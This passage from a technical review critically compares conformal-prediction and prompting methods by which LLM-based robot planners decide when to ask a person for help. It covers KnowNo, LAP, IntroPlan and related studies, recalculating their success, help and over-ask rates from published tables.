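To find the level at which Simple Set matched KnowNo, Ren and colleagues had to know how often it succeeded at each level they tried, which requires tasks labelled with the right answer. This tuning is a form of calibration by trial and error, without a guarantee. The "uncalibrated" planner in the table therefore already had much of the benefit of calibration.

The relevant comparison depends on whether the user has labelled tasks. Someone with none can't run KnowNo and would have to use Simple Set's level without calibrating it, which leads to an 87% help rate. Someone with 400 labelled tasks could tune either rule, so the relevant benefit of KnowNo is a help rate 14 points lower, along with the assurance that its success rate will hold up on new tasks from the same source.

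Each test also covers only one success level. The rules could be closer together, or further apart, at 95%.

Ren and colleagues left Ensemble Set out of the hardware trials because of its cost, and left out the prompting baselines, Prompt Set and Binary, because these can miss the success level the user asked for. But they could have measured Binary's success rate and set KnowNo's target to match it. This would have been worth doing, because Binary had done well at some success levels in the simulator. Without that comparison, the hardware results give no evidence on whether KnowNo asks for help less often than Binary.

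### "Put the soda in the drawer"

Ren and colleagues list seven kitchen tasks in which KnowNo acted correctly without help while Simple Set asked for help. In one, the counter holds a Sprite, a bag of chips and a Coke, and the person says "Put the soda in the drawer". There are two drawers, top and middle. The labelled answer is to put the Coke in the top drawer.

KnowNo's prediction set contained only that action, so the robot went ahead. Simple Set also included the Coke in the middle drawer and the Sprite in the top drawer, so the robot asked for help. Nothing in the instruction favours the top drawer. Ren and colleagues attribute KnowNo's choice to the language model's bias towards the top drawer over the middle one. The model also had to pick the right soda, since only the Coke was labelled correct. If all four combinations of soda and drawer were equally likely, the same choice would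 be wrong three times out of four.

This task counts as a success for both planners and as a question for Simple Set only. It therefore adds to KnowNo's measured reduction in questions, although most people would say Simple Set's question was the better response. If the person had wanted the middle drawer, KnowNo would have failed without asking, and Simple Set would have succeeded.

Two more of the seven examples look like lucky guesses. In one, a person says "I drank it already. Can you dispose of it?" with both a Red Bull and a bottled tea on the counter. In the other, a person wants an expired soda thrown away when there are three sodas. In the remaining four, the person would have accepted more than one object, and KnowNo was plainly right not to ask for help. Simple Set's second option in those tasks was always a bad one, such as fetching rice chips for someone who wants a healthy snack,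 so KnowNo avoided unnecessary questions. But Ren and colleagues sampled the seven from tasks that KnowNo got right, so the sample excludes unlucky guesses.

The overall success rate includes the unlucky guesses, and calibration lowers the cutoff because of them, but perhaps not far enough. Instructions that leave a location open make up a seventh of the kitchen tasks. If the model always guessed between two equally likely places for these, it would be wrong in about 7% of all tasks, well within the 15% that the user allows. The guarantee could then hold even if the robot always guessed wrong, without asking, for a person who keeps soda in the middle drawer.

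Ren and colleagues don't report the overstep rate, which would show how common such mistakes are. KnowNo acted without asking for help in 33% of kitchen tasks and chose the wrong action in 13% of all kitchen tasks. If it made all of those errors without asking, 39% of its unaided actions were wrong. The true figure is lower if it made some of them after asking.

### Two arms and a failed question

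The two-arm setup shows that a planner can ask for help and still fail. Each arm reaches only part of the table, so the robot may have to know which side the person is standing on before it can hand over a mango. Ren and colleagues call every instruction in this test ambiguous, although some of the instruction patterns they print, such as picking up an object "with the left arm", seem clear.

With a target of 85%, KnowNo asked for help in 92% of tasks and reached 84% plan success. It acted alone in only 8% of tasks but failed in 16%, so at least half of its failures came in tasks where it had asked. Those tasks failed because the right action was missing from the prediction set and the person had to stop the robot. This happened in at least about 9% of its requests for help.

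The high help rate is reasonable for such instructions, but it is above the minimum. If both arms were equally likely to be the right choice in every task, the minimum would be 70%, as in the numeric test. In ten physical trials, the robot asked for help nine times and succeeded nine times. These trials had no Simple Set run for comparison.

### Changing the language model

Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen tasks with two other language models, without the physical robot. With GPT-3.5, plan success stayed at 87% but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options lettered D and E over A and B, and its prediction sets grew to 2.50 options on average. The 19-point increase from changing the model is larger than the 14-point difference between the KnowNo and Simple Set rules with the original model. In Ivanova and colleagues' rerun with a later version of GPT-3.5,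 the robot succeeded in 79% of tasks with a help rate of 80%.

A version of PaLM-2L with extra training in following instructions gave 86% plan success and the same 67% help rate as the original. Its prediction sets averaged 1.86 options instead of 2.22, mostly because fewer of them held three or four, so the person would have shorter lists to choose from. Ren and colleagues ran only KnowNo with these models, so it is unknown whether KnowNo would keep its lead over Simple Set.

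A current model can be harder to use in the same planner. Derner notes in *CATWAY* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether a robot should act, ask or refuse, that current proprietary models often don't reveal the probabilities that KnowNo and Simple Set both use. The alternatives are to sample the model's answer many times or ask it to state a probability, but both produce new scores that need their own calibration. Derner adds that the conformal guarantee doesn't hold when the domain changes, so a robot that moves from a kitchen to a factory also needs new labelled tasks.

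### From the right plan to a finished task

KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of action, so the robot can still fail to carry it out. In the food sorting, the suction gripper failed only once in KnowNo's 50 trials and twice in Simple Set's, leaving task success rates of 74% and 72%. Ren and colleagues had put clear tape on foods such as the donut and the waffle so that the gripper could hold them. They also avoided putting similar-looking items on the table together, because the camera system confused the peanut butter with the meat patty.

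In the kitchen, RT-1, a learned control system that works directly from what the robot observes, controlled most of the robot's movements, while a few hard tasks used scripted movements. The movements succeeded only about 86% of the time, so KnowNo's 87% plan success became 76% task success, nine points below the 85% the user had asked for. Physical failures caused nearly as many failed tasks as planning errors did.

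Asking more questions can't do much about failed movements. To finish 85% of tasks with movements that work 86% of the time, the planner would have to choose correctly in 99% of tasks, which would mean asking for help much more often. Ren and colleagues name the calibration of perception and movement as future work. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* takes a step in that direction. Its robot samples several possible movements from its own control system, predicts where each would lead and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then judges the descriptions, and conformal prediction decides which movements stay in the set. The options are therefore movements the robot's controller has proposed, but the guarantee still depends on how well the predicted results match what the robot does.

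## Feasibility scores: fewer requests from a better confidence score

In the food and kitchen trials, KnowNo and Simple Set used the same confidence scores but different rules for turning them into a decision. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, kept KnowNo's rule, a single cutoff for every option, and changed the scores. Their planner, LAP, lowers the score of any action that looks impossible or unsafe in the scene.

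The two researchers, at the University of Maryland, renamed the planner LBAP in June 2025, and *LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2025) appeared at the robotics conference IROS that October. They had earlier presented a feasibility metric, and they now describe the method as Bayesian inference that draws on the scene and on the model's knowledge of the world. Both versions report over 33% less human help at a success rate of 70% on a real robot. The formula and detailed measurements below come from the October 2024 version of LAP.

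### Confidence times feasibility

LAP gets its options and confidence scores in the same way as KnowNo. It then gives each option a feasibility score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the two scores:

new score = confidence score × feasibility score.

The cutoff then applies to the new scores.

Mullen and Manocha tried three ways to get the feasibility score. The one that needs the least computation uses the robot's existing list of objects. An option scores 1 if it mentions only objects on the list, and 0 otherwise. This catches a common error in which the model invents an object because the person mentioned it.

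The second uses a vision model that can look for any named object in the camera image. The score is the average probability the model gives to the objects in the option. It drops to 0 if the model finds an object in the same place as one already on the list, because the planner has probably given one object two names.

The third score also comes from a prompt, which gives the language model the scene and one option and has it judge whether the action is "possible and safe". The score is the probability the model assigns to the answer "True". Unlike the other two, this score can penalise an action whose objects are all present, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

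The product resembles Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability (here the model's confidence) by the weight of new evidence (here feasibility). Bayes' rule also divides by the total so that the results add up to one, but LAP's formula leaves this step out.

### An invented coffee cup

Mullen and Manocha illustrate the method with a person who asks for a coffee cup from the living room. The robot's list has a cup, a mug, a cat, a table and a couch. The language model's top-ranked option is to pick up the "coffee cup", which isn't on the list.

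| Option | Confidence | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up coffee cup | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Pick up mug | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| Pick up cup | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| Go to table | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 |

With a cutoff of 0.2, the coffee cup and the mug both pass on confidence alone, so the robot asks the person to choose between them, even though the coffee cup doesn't exist. If the robot uses the products instead, only the mug passes, and the robot fetches it without asking.

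Adjusting the cutoff on the raw scores could not have achieved this, because the coffee cup ranks above the mug and no cutoff would leave only the mug. A cutoff between 0.10 and 0.35 leaves the same two options, while one between 0.35 and 0.45 leaves only the coffee cup, so the robot goes to fetch something that doesn't exist. The feasibility score helps by changing how the options rank.

The example also has a real ambiguity, since the person could have meant the cup. LAP chooses the mug because the language model scored it higher, so if the person wanted the cup, the robot brings the wrong object without asking.

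### The tests

Mullen and Manocha used Ren and colleagues' simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks, with GPT-4 as the language model. They compared LAP with KnowNo, Prompt Set, Binary and No Help.

The real-world tests used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, because no suitable robot with an arm was available. The TurtleBot drove to its chosen object, a person put the object in its basket, and it drove on to the destination. The person's lifting didn't count as help. A task succeeded if the robot named the right actions, stopped within a metre of its target and faced it. As in Ren and colleagues' study, the robot also received a correct list of the objects in the scene, which suits a method that checks options against that list.

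In 20 additional scenarios, the vision-language model LLaVA made the list instead. It invented objects in four of them, and the vision-based score helped screen these out. Otherwise, the list-based score still did better.

In the simulator, Mullen and Manocha gave the model one set of worked examples for all three kinds of vague instruction. They learned from Ren and colleagues that the original study had used different examples for each kind, and considered this unrealistic because a robot doesn't know in advance how an instruction will be vague. A lack of vague directions in the examples therefore probably doesn't explain Prompt Set's 35% success in the original spatial test.

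### A drop of 21 points in both tests

| Test | Success rate | KnowNo's help rate | LAP's help rate | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tabletop | 60% | 30.1% | 8.9% | 21.2 | 70% |
| Kitchen, real robot | 70% | 63% | 42% | 21 | 33% |

Mullen and Manocha emphasise relative reductions of over 70% and over 33%. In percentage points, the two drops are practically equal, and the first looks twice as large only because KnowNo asked for less help to begin with in that case. For comparison, KnowNo asked for help 14 points less often than Simple Set in Ren and colleagues' kitchen trials, a 17% relative reduction, though at a higher success rate and with a different language model.

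A success rate of 60% is also a modest target on the tabletop. If the three kinds of instruction are equally common, a robot that understood English perfectly and never asked for help would get nearly all the attribute tasks right, half of the numeric ones and about a third of the spatial ones, or roughly 60% overall. LAP came close to that with few questions, which is a good result, but at this level both planners are guessing at most of the vague instructions.

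The help rates may also be too low for both planners. Like Liang and colleagues, Mullen and Manocha don't count an empty prediction set as a request, although LAP's rule is to ask in that case too. Multiplying by feasibility never raises a score, so at the same cutoff LAP has at least as many empty sets as KnowNo.

The area under the curve of success rate against help rate summarises performance across all the cutoffs. In simulation, LAP scored 0.780 and KnowNo 0.699; in the kitchen, LAP scored 0.72 and KnowNo 0.67. If the curves cover every help rate from 0% to 100%, the area equals the average success rate, so for the same amount of help, LAP's success rate was on average eight percentage points higher in simulation and five points higher in the kitchen.

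The same improvement can appear as a success rate 5 points higher or a help rate 21 points lower. If it takes about four extra questions to gain one extra success, a planner that is five successes ahead can ask about 20 fewer questions and still succeed as often as the other planner. Which figure matters more depends on whether the user wants fewer interruptions or fewer mistakes.

The feasibility score based on the object list alone did best in simulation, but in the kitchen the best version multiplied that score by the prompt-based one. Mullen and Manocha noticed an improvement there on tasks with a safety component. Part of that improvement may come from the prompt, because one of its worked examples labels putting a metal bowl in the microwave as "False", and one of the test instructions is also to place a bowl in the microwave.

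In simulation, Binary, which only asks the model whether it is certain, had a success rate of 77% and came close to LAP's curve. Since LAP's curve was above KnowNo's at almost all success rates, a simple prompt to GPT-4 may have done about as well as KnowNo's letter scores there. Prompt Set again did poorly, with a success rate below 60%.

### Other models and fine-tuning

LAP also did better than KnowNo in the kitchen with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, and by a wider margin than with GPT-4. With GPT-4-Turbo, it reached its highest success rate at half of KnowNo's help rate. That rate was limited because GPT-4-Turbo often responded to the instruction with a clarifying question instead of listing options, and no confidence score can pick out the right action if it isn't among the candidates.

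Mullen and Manocha also tested whether fine-tuning would work better than adding a score. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best OpenAI model then available for fine-tuning, on simulated tasks, and left out some kinds of ambiguity to see whether the training carried over to them. Help rates rose by 14% on average, mostly because of the kinds left out. Fine-tuning the step that scores the options lowered help rates by less than 5% on average, but the robot asked more often about the kinds left out. It is unclear whether these changes are relative or in percentage points. The fine-tuned models did worse than LAP with GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned, at most success rates.

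This evidence comes from one older model and a narrow set of training tasks. Wang and colleagues have since fine-tuned a model to produce smaller prediction sets.

### What a swept cutoff measures

In these experiments, neither LAP nor KnowNo was calibrated. Mullen and Manocha applied cutoffs from 0.0000001 to 0.7 to both planners' scores and recorded the success and help rates at each one. Plotting success rate against help rate gives a curve for each planner, and the comparison is between these two curves.

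Conformal prediction would only pick one point on each curve, by setting t = 1 − q̂. The curve the study labels "KnowNo" therefore shows KnowNo's score with every possible cutoff, and LAP's advantage comes entirely from its score.

The confidence scores in a task add up to one, so two options can't both be above 0.5. From a cutoff of 0.5 onward in the sweep, the counted help rate is zero and a higher cutoff only produces more empty sets.

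A score can be better in this sense without being a more accurate probability, because the curve depends on how the scores rank across all options and all tasks. If someone squared every confidence score in every task, 0.9 would become 0.81 and 0.45 would become about 0.20. The new scores would be poor probabilities, but squaring the cutoff as well would give the same prediction sets, and so the same curve. LAP can improve the curve because its multiplier differs from option to option. Rescaling the products within each task, as Bayes' rule requires, can also change the curve, because the divisor differs from task to task.

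The same distinction applies to *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*. Its method, CURE, combines trained estimates of how clear the instruction is, how familiar the task is and how likely the plan is to succeed. The comparison ranks tasks from most to least uncertain and assumes a person successfully takes over the most uncertain ones. It represents KnowNo by the probability of its top option, without a prediction set or calibrated cutoff.

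The published area is also normalised:

normalised area = (actual area − random area) / (perfect area − random area).

A planner that asks at random scores 0, and one that asks in exactly the tasks it would fail scores 1. KnowNo scored 0.351 on the tabletop, about a third of the way from random to perfect. The earlier suspicion that such a low score must reflect a partial curve or failed questions was mistaken.

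Normalising makes the differences look large. If the robot succeeds in a share y of tasks without help, the random area is (1 + y)/2 and the perfect area is 1 − (1 − y)²/2. The gap between them, y(1 − y)/2, is never more than 0.125. In the kitchen, CURE scored 0.534 and KnowNo 0.395. If both have the same unaided success rate, that lead amounts to less than two percentage points of success, averaged over all help rates. On the tabletop, where CURE scored 0.732, its lead amounts to at most about five points.

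One variant in that study takes an approach similar to LAP's. It multiplied KnowNo's confidence by the estimated chance that the plan would succeed, and halved the result if a prompt classified the instruction as ambiguous. This raised KnowNo's kitchen score from 0.395 to 0.501. Unlike LAP, the variant needs a trained network, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs has to be trained for each set of tasks.

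### Whether calibration reduces questions

As in the comparison with Simple Set, calibration can't change a planner's tradeoff between success rate and number of questions. It can reduce questions if the cutoff was too low, though the success rate normally falls too, and it adds questions if the cutoff was too high. If a calibrated planner asks less than an uncalibrated one at equal success, it must have a better confidence score or a better rule for forming the set.

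The word "calibrate" can cause confusion because it refers to two different operations. Mullen and Manocha write that Bayesian inference helps to "more accurately calibrate" the robot's confidence, meaning it brings the confidence closer to the real chance of success. This can reduce questions if it improves the ranking. The word can also refer to choosing a cutoff from labelled tasks.

A user can't tell from LAP's results which cutoff would give 70% success in a new kitchen. Finding that cutoff still takes labelled tasks, which the planner could use to calibrate on LAP's products exactly as KnowNo does on raw confidence.

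The list-based score can be exactly 0 for the right action, for instance if an object is called a "cube" in the option and a "block" in the list. With 400 calibration tasks and a target of 85%, 60 such errors would push the calibrated cutoff down to 0, so even the invented options would stay in the set.

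## Unnecessary questions on unambiguous instructions: the Introspective Planning study

Liang and colleagues at Princeton University tried to improve confidence scores in a way other than multiplying them by feasibility. Their planner, IntroPlan, has the language model write out which options fit the instruction, and why, before it chooses. They also separately counted questions about instructions that were already clear, which a plain help rate combines with useful ones.

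### Explaining before choosing

IntroPlan uses a knowledge base of worked examples. A person supplies a set of tasks, 400 in the main tests, and marks every valid action for each. The language model receives the task, the lettered options and the correct answers, and writes an explanation of why those answers are right. In one example, an orange soda and a Pepsi are on the counter and the person says "Put that drink in the top drawer". According to the explanation, "drink" could mean either, so both are valid.

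When a new instruction arrives, the planner generates options, much as KnowNo does. It then finds the three stored instructions closest in meaning by turning each instruction into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. It adds their explanations to the prompt as examples, and the model writes an explanation for the new task.

The planner then chooses in one of two ways. In the direct version, the model lists every option it classifies as valid, and the robot asks for help when the list has more than one entry. In the conformal version, the planner prompts the model for a single letter and applies a calibrated cutoff to the letter probabilities, as in KnowNo. This version differs from KnowNo mainly in the explanations that come before the letter question.

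A poster by Liang and colleagues shows the intended behaviour with two instructions. In the first, a person wants "the bowl" on the cooktop, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. Plastic can't take direct heat, so the robot should use the metal bowl without asking. In the second, a person wants cookies baked, and there is a glass tray, a metal tray and a plastic tray. Ruling out plastic still leaves two trays, so the robot should ask which to use.

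### Two kitchens and four prompting baselines

Liang and colleagues used two sets of kitchen tasks. The ordinary set has the same mix of instruction types as Ren and colleagues' kitchen trials. To introduce hazards, the safety set adds an oven, a deep fryer, trays and pans of various materials, and items that don't belong in a microwave, such as phones and sweaters. A few of its instructions, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, are unsafe under any interpretation. For these, the right answer is "an option not listed here", which the prompt instructs the model to choose.

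Each set has 400 tasks for calibration and 200 for testing. The conformal planners had a target of 85%. The language models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, called GPT-4 below. No robot moved, so the success rates measure only the choice of action.

Besides KnowNo, the comparison includes four prompting methods without calibration:

- Prompt Set, as before, lists the possibly correct options after seeing a few examples.
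- Prompt Set + CoT does the same but writes out its reasoning first. CoT stands for "chain of thought".
- Retrieval-Q-CoT looks up similar examples, as IntroPlan does, but the model wrote their explanations without seeing the correct answers.
- Auto-CoT groups the training tasks into clusters and takes examples from different clusters, so that the prompt covers varied situations.

Binary, which simply labels its own plan "Certain" or "Uncertain", is missing, although it had done well in two earlier tabletop comparisons.

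### Asking about half of the clear instructions

These are the results for the safety set with GPT-4, in percent:

| Planner | Success | Help | Over-ask | Overstep | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Prompt Set | 82.5 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 73.5 |
| Prompt Set + CoT | 87.5 | 67.0 | 10.3 | 30.8 | 79.0 |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 88.0 | 65.0 | 2.6 | 26.1 | 81.5 |
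| Auto-CoT | 85.5 | 62.5 | 1.3 | 37.3 | 77.5 |
| IntroPlan, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 |
| IntroPlan, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 |

KnowNo and the prompted planner, Prompt Set, succeeded almost equally often, differing by four tasks in 200. But KnowNo asked for help more often, by 14.5 percentage points across all tasks, and did so on 51.3% of the clear instructions, compared with 3.8% for Prompt Set. Ren and colleagues' hardware trials did not include this comparison.

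The conformal version of IntroPlan used the same rule and target as KnowNo, but it asked unnecessary questions in only 6.4% of clear tasks and its help rate was 14.5 points lower, so conformal prediction itself doesn't explain KnowNo's unnecessary questions. IntroPlan's explanations improved the scores, which led to fewer questions, as had happened when Mullen and Manocha added feasibility.

In their poster, Liang and colleagues sum up the older methods by saying that direct prompting oversteps and conformal prediction over-asks. The claim about conformal prediction fits the table well. The claim about direct prompting is less obvious, because KnowNo and Prompt Set have nearly the same overstep rate. But Prompt Set acted without asking more often, so its oversteps come to about 13% of all tasks, compared with about 8% for KnowNo.

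Some of KnowNo's over-asking on this set also comes from the definition of a needless question, which includes asking whether to microwave the metal bowl or the plastic one.

### Counting the needless questions

The paper gives only rates, but they imply the task counts for the ordinary kitchen set. With GPT-4, every over-ask rate is a multiple of 1/63: 47.6% is 30/63, 11.1% is 7/63 and 3.2% is 2/63. The set must therefore contain 63 unambiguous tasks and 137 ambiguous ones. KnowNo asked for help on 72% of these 200 tasks, or 144, of which 30 were unambiguous and 114 ambiguous.

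The counts in this table are a calculation from the published rates, not figures from the paper. The success rates are as published.

| Planner (GPT-4, ordinary set) | Questions | Needless | Ambiguous tasks caught, of 137 | Ambiguous tasks missed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 144 | 30 | 114 | 23 | 83.0% |
| Prompt Set | 131 | 7 | 124 | 13 | 90.0% |
| Prompt Set + CoT | 145 | 15 | 130 | 7 | 93.0% |
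| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 141 | 7 | 134 | 3 | 96.5% |
| Auto-CoT | 144 | 15 | 129 | 8 | 97.0% |
| IntroPlan, conformal | 121 | 2 | 119 | 18 | 83.0% |
| IntroPlan, direct | 137 | 2 | 135 | 2 | 99.5% |

If KnowNo had asked its 144 questions at random, about 45 would have been unnecessary and about 99 would have been on ambiguous tasks. It actually asked 30 unnecessary questions and 114 on ambiguous tasks, so its scores carried some information about which tasks were ambiguous, but not much.

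Prompt Set asked fewer questions than KnowNo, including fewer unnecessary ones. It also missed fewer ambiguous tasks and succeeded more often. Prompt Set therefore did better here whether a user minds interruptions or mistakes more.

The choice between Prompt Set and conformal IntroPlan depends on the user. Conformal IntroPlan asked five fewer needless questions than Prompt Set but missed five more ambiguous tasks, so Prompt Set is preferable if a missed ambiguity is worse than a needless question. In CATWAY, Derner assigns a penalty of 1 to a question about a clear instruction and 5 to acting on an ambiguous one. With those penalties, the total is 72 for Prompt Set, 92 for conformal IntroPlan, 145 for KnowNo and 12 for direct IntroPlan.

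The same calculation does not work for the safety set. Its over-ask rates imply 78 clear tasks and 122 ambiguous ones, but the direct version of IntroPlan asked questions in 135 tasks, and none of those questions counted as needless. Perhaps some of the unsafe instructions belong to neither group. This discrepancy is too small to reverse the contrast between 51.3% and 3.8%, but the exact numbers of questions used to calculate those rates are uncertain.

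The overstep rate also includes some actions that were correct. With GPT-3.5 on the ordinary set, Auto-CoT acted without asking in 118 tasks and had an overstep rate of 66.1%, or 78 oversteps. It failed in only 57 of all 200 tasks, so the robot must have done what the person wanted in at least 21 of the oversteps. Liang and colleagues define an overstep to include "over-confident" choices, which is reasonable, but it seems to mean that a lucky guess can count as one.

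### When the model is weaker

Prompting looks much worse with GPT-3.5. These are the results for the safety set, in percent:

| Planner (GPT-3.5, safety set) | Success | Help | Over-ask | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 10.0 |
| Prompt Set | 69.5 | 57.0 | 20.5 | 47.0 |
| Prompt Set + CoT | 69.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 55.5 |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 66.0 | 54.0 | 3.8 | 47.0 |
| Auto-CoT | 44.0 | 38.0 | 1.3 | 25.0 |
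| IntroPlan, conformal | 85.0 | 71.5 | 9.0 | 51.0 |
| IntroPlan, direct | 91.0 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |

KnowNo's success rate was 84.5% with both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, while Prompt Set's fell from 82.5% with GPT-4 to 69.5% with GPT-3.5. KnowNo's help rate rose from 77.5% with GPT-4 to 94% with GPT-3.5, because calibration compensates for poor scores with larger prediction sets. Prompt Set's help rate fell from 63% to 57%, even though its success rate was lower with GPT-3.5. Users would therefore notice the problem through frequent questions with KnowNo, but only through mistakes with Prompt Set.

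This is the study's best case for calibration, but KnowNo maintained its success rate by asking for help in almost every task. Many of its questions were no use. It failed in 15.5% of tasks and acted without asking in only 6%, so in at least 9.5% of tasks it asked and the intended action was not among the options. Some of the extra help did raise its success rate, and with a target near 70% it would have asked less often, so the 37-point gap in help rates between KnowNo and Prompt Set does not consist entirely of unnecessary questions.

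On the ordinary set with GPT-3.5, the over-ask rates again convert to whole numbers of tasks. KnowNo asked 149 questions, of which 39 were unnecessary and 110 were about the 137 ambiguous tasks. Prompt Set asked 140, of which 22 were unnecessary and 118 were about ambiguous tasks. Prompt Set's questions were therefore better targeted even with the weaker model, but it succeeded in only 77% of tasks, against 83% for KnowNo. Its lists must have left out the intended action more often.

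KnowNo's help rate in this test was 74.5%. With GPT-3.5 on similar tasks, Ivanova and colleagues measured 80% and Ren and colleagues measured 86%, so a gap of a few points between planners from different papers is little evidence that one asks for help less often than the other.

#### Hazards that GPT-4 missed

Prompting could also fail with GPT-4. Liang and colleagues ran a separate test with only safety-critical tasks:

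| Planner (GPT-4, safety-critical tasks only) | Success | Help | Exact set | Sets with an unsafe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 83% | 78% | 22% | 64% |
| Prompt Set | 55% | 43% | 54% | 31% |
| Prompt Set + CoT | 47% | 30% | 44% | 54% |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 55% | 37% | 54% | 40% |
| Auto-CoT | 45% | 29% | 42% | 52% |
| IntroPlan, direct | 93% | 72% | 90% | 6% |

Prompt Set's success rate was 28 points below KnowNo's, and it also asked too rarely. The direct version of IntroPlan offered more than one option in 72% of tasks and had exactly the right options in 90%, so between 62% and 82% of tasks must have had several valid actions. Prompt Set asked in 43%, so it acted without asking in at least 19% of all tasks even though several actions were valid.

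Prompt Set + CoT, which writes out its reasoning first, asked less often than Prompt Set, but it also succeeded less often and included more unsafe options. Liang and colleagues say that reasoning written without human answers was often misleading. Reasoning alone therefore can't replace the human-marked answers in IntroPlan's knowledge base.

KnowNo's 83% needs some qualification too, because 64% of its prediction sets contained a potentially unsafe option. It succeeded by handing the decision to a person, and the success rate assumes that this person never picks the metal bowl by mistake. (Every rate in this test is a whole percentage, so it probably used 100 tasks and not the 200 that the paper describes. A 28-point gap is far too large to be chance in either case.)

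#### Later models

GPT-4 closed most of the gap between prompting and calibration on the mixed sets, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether better models will make prompting sufficient. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robot agents hold back when they should, sorts their failures into types. In 964 cases, the model picked one plausible target for an ambiguous request and went ahead as if it were certain, for example by moving the wooden block on the right when the instruction didn't say which block. In another 430, it invented a target that wasn't in the scene.

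Derner compared prompts with a calibrated but non-conformal planner on three small models. The planner estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then picks the response with the lowest expected cost. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28 per task, against 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs and an agent with no safeguard. The difference was significant in all 18 comparisons. In two new kinds of workplace, it was significant in only 9 of 18, but no significant difference favored the alternatives. The planner needs eleven model responses per decision instead of one.

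These results fit the pattern seen with GPT-3.5, where calibration helps most when the model is weak. They don't show how a current large model would do with a plain prompt on Liang and colleagues' tasks.

### Only clear, only ambiguous and unfamiliar tasks

Liang and colleagues also tested the planners on 200 clear instructions, 200 ambiguous ones and 100 tasks with new objects and instructions. They left the conformal version of IntroPlan out of these tests. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the help rate, in percent.

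| Planner | Model | Only clear | Only ambiguous | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 90.5 / 67.0 | 84.5 / 86.5 | 80.0 / 86.0 |
| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 95.0 / 36.5 | 93.5 / 85.5 | 85.0 / 61.0 |
| Prompt Set | Same row for both | 81.0 / 36.0 | 80.0 / 90.5 | 73.0 / 64.0 |
| Prompt Set + CoT | GPT-3.5 | 79.5 / 32.5 | 80.5 / 92.0 | 75.0 / 69.0 |
| Prompt Set + CoT | GPT-4 | 87.5 / 16.5 | 91.0 / 89.0 | 87.0 / 72.0 |
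| Retrieval-Q-CoT | GPT-3.5 | 78.0 / 12.0 | 71.0 / 74.0 | 68.0 / 56.0 |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | GPT-4 | 86.5 / 8.5 | 93.5 / 88.5 | 91.0 / 66.0 |
| Auto-CoT | GPT-3.5 | 78.5 / 2.0 | 72.0 / 60.5 | 67.0 / 43.0 |
| Auto-CoT | GPT-4 | 93.5 / 23.5 | 93.5 / 89.0 | 91.5 / 73.0 |
| IntroPlan, direct | GPT-3.5 | 91.0 / 14.5 | 94.0 / 97.5 | 88.0 / 70.0 |
| IntroPlan, direct | GPT-4 | 98.5 / 1.0 | 98.5 / 90.5 | 92.0 / 65.0 |

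Prompt Set has the same figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in all three tests, including the exact set rates, which the table here leaves out. This is almost certainly a copying error, and the repeated row probably belongs to GPT-3.5. On the ordinary set, Prompt Set over-asked in 34.9% of clear tasks with GPT-3.5 and 11.1% with GPT-4, and the repeated row's 36.0% is much closer to the GPT-3.5 rate. The published GPT-4 rates of 36.5% for KnowNo and 36.0% for Prompt Set therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that the two methods over-ask equally often with that model.

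Every question about a clear instruction is unnecessary, so the help rate on these instructions is also the over-ask rate. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 cut KnowNo's over-ask rate by nearly half, from 67% to 36.5%. Its help rate on ambiguous instructions barely changed, and it did not miss more ambiguous tasks. Auto-CoT's over-ask rate rose from 2% to 23.5%, but with GPT-3.5 it hardly asked for help at all and missed about 40% of the ambiguous tasks.

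KnowNo was calibrated on tasks from the ordinary mix, so its guarantee doesn't apply to any of these three tests. With GPT-4, it succeeded in 95% of the clear tasks and 93.5% of the ambiguous ones. A mixture of the two should give about 94%, but KnowNo scored 83% on the ordinary mix, so the separate tests must have been easier than the same kinds of task in the mix. Differences in coverage between types of task are a wider problem for conformal planners.

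IntroPlan's lead was smaller on unfamiliar tasks. With GPT-4, its direct version succeeded in 92% of them and Retrieval-Q-CoT in 91%, a difference of one task, and their help rates were within a point of each other. IntroPlan still listed exactly the valid options more often, in 84% of tasks against 76%. With GPT-3.5, its success rate was 20 points higher than Retrieval-Q-CoT's. The human-marked answers seem to matter most when the model is weak or the new task resembles a stored one.

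### One acceptable option or all of them

Some of the measures are unfair to KnowNo. If either a Coke or a Pepsi would do, Ren and colleagues require the prediction set to include at least one of them. The exact set rate counts a set with only one of the drinks as an error. KnowNo's low exact set rates, such as 37.5% on the safety set with GPT-4, therefore partly reflect a requirement it was not designed to meet.

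The labels raise a similar problem. At most three of the seven instruction types in Ren and colleagues' mix need a question, which comes to about 86 tasks in 200. But Liang and colleagues must have counted 137 tasks as ambiguous, far more than chance could explain if they used the same mix. They presumably included many instructions that either of two objects would satisfy. For these instructions, asking "Coke or Pepsi?" counts as correct even if the person doesn't care.

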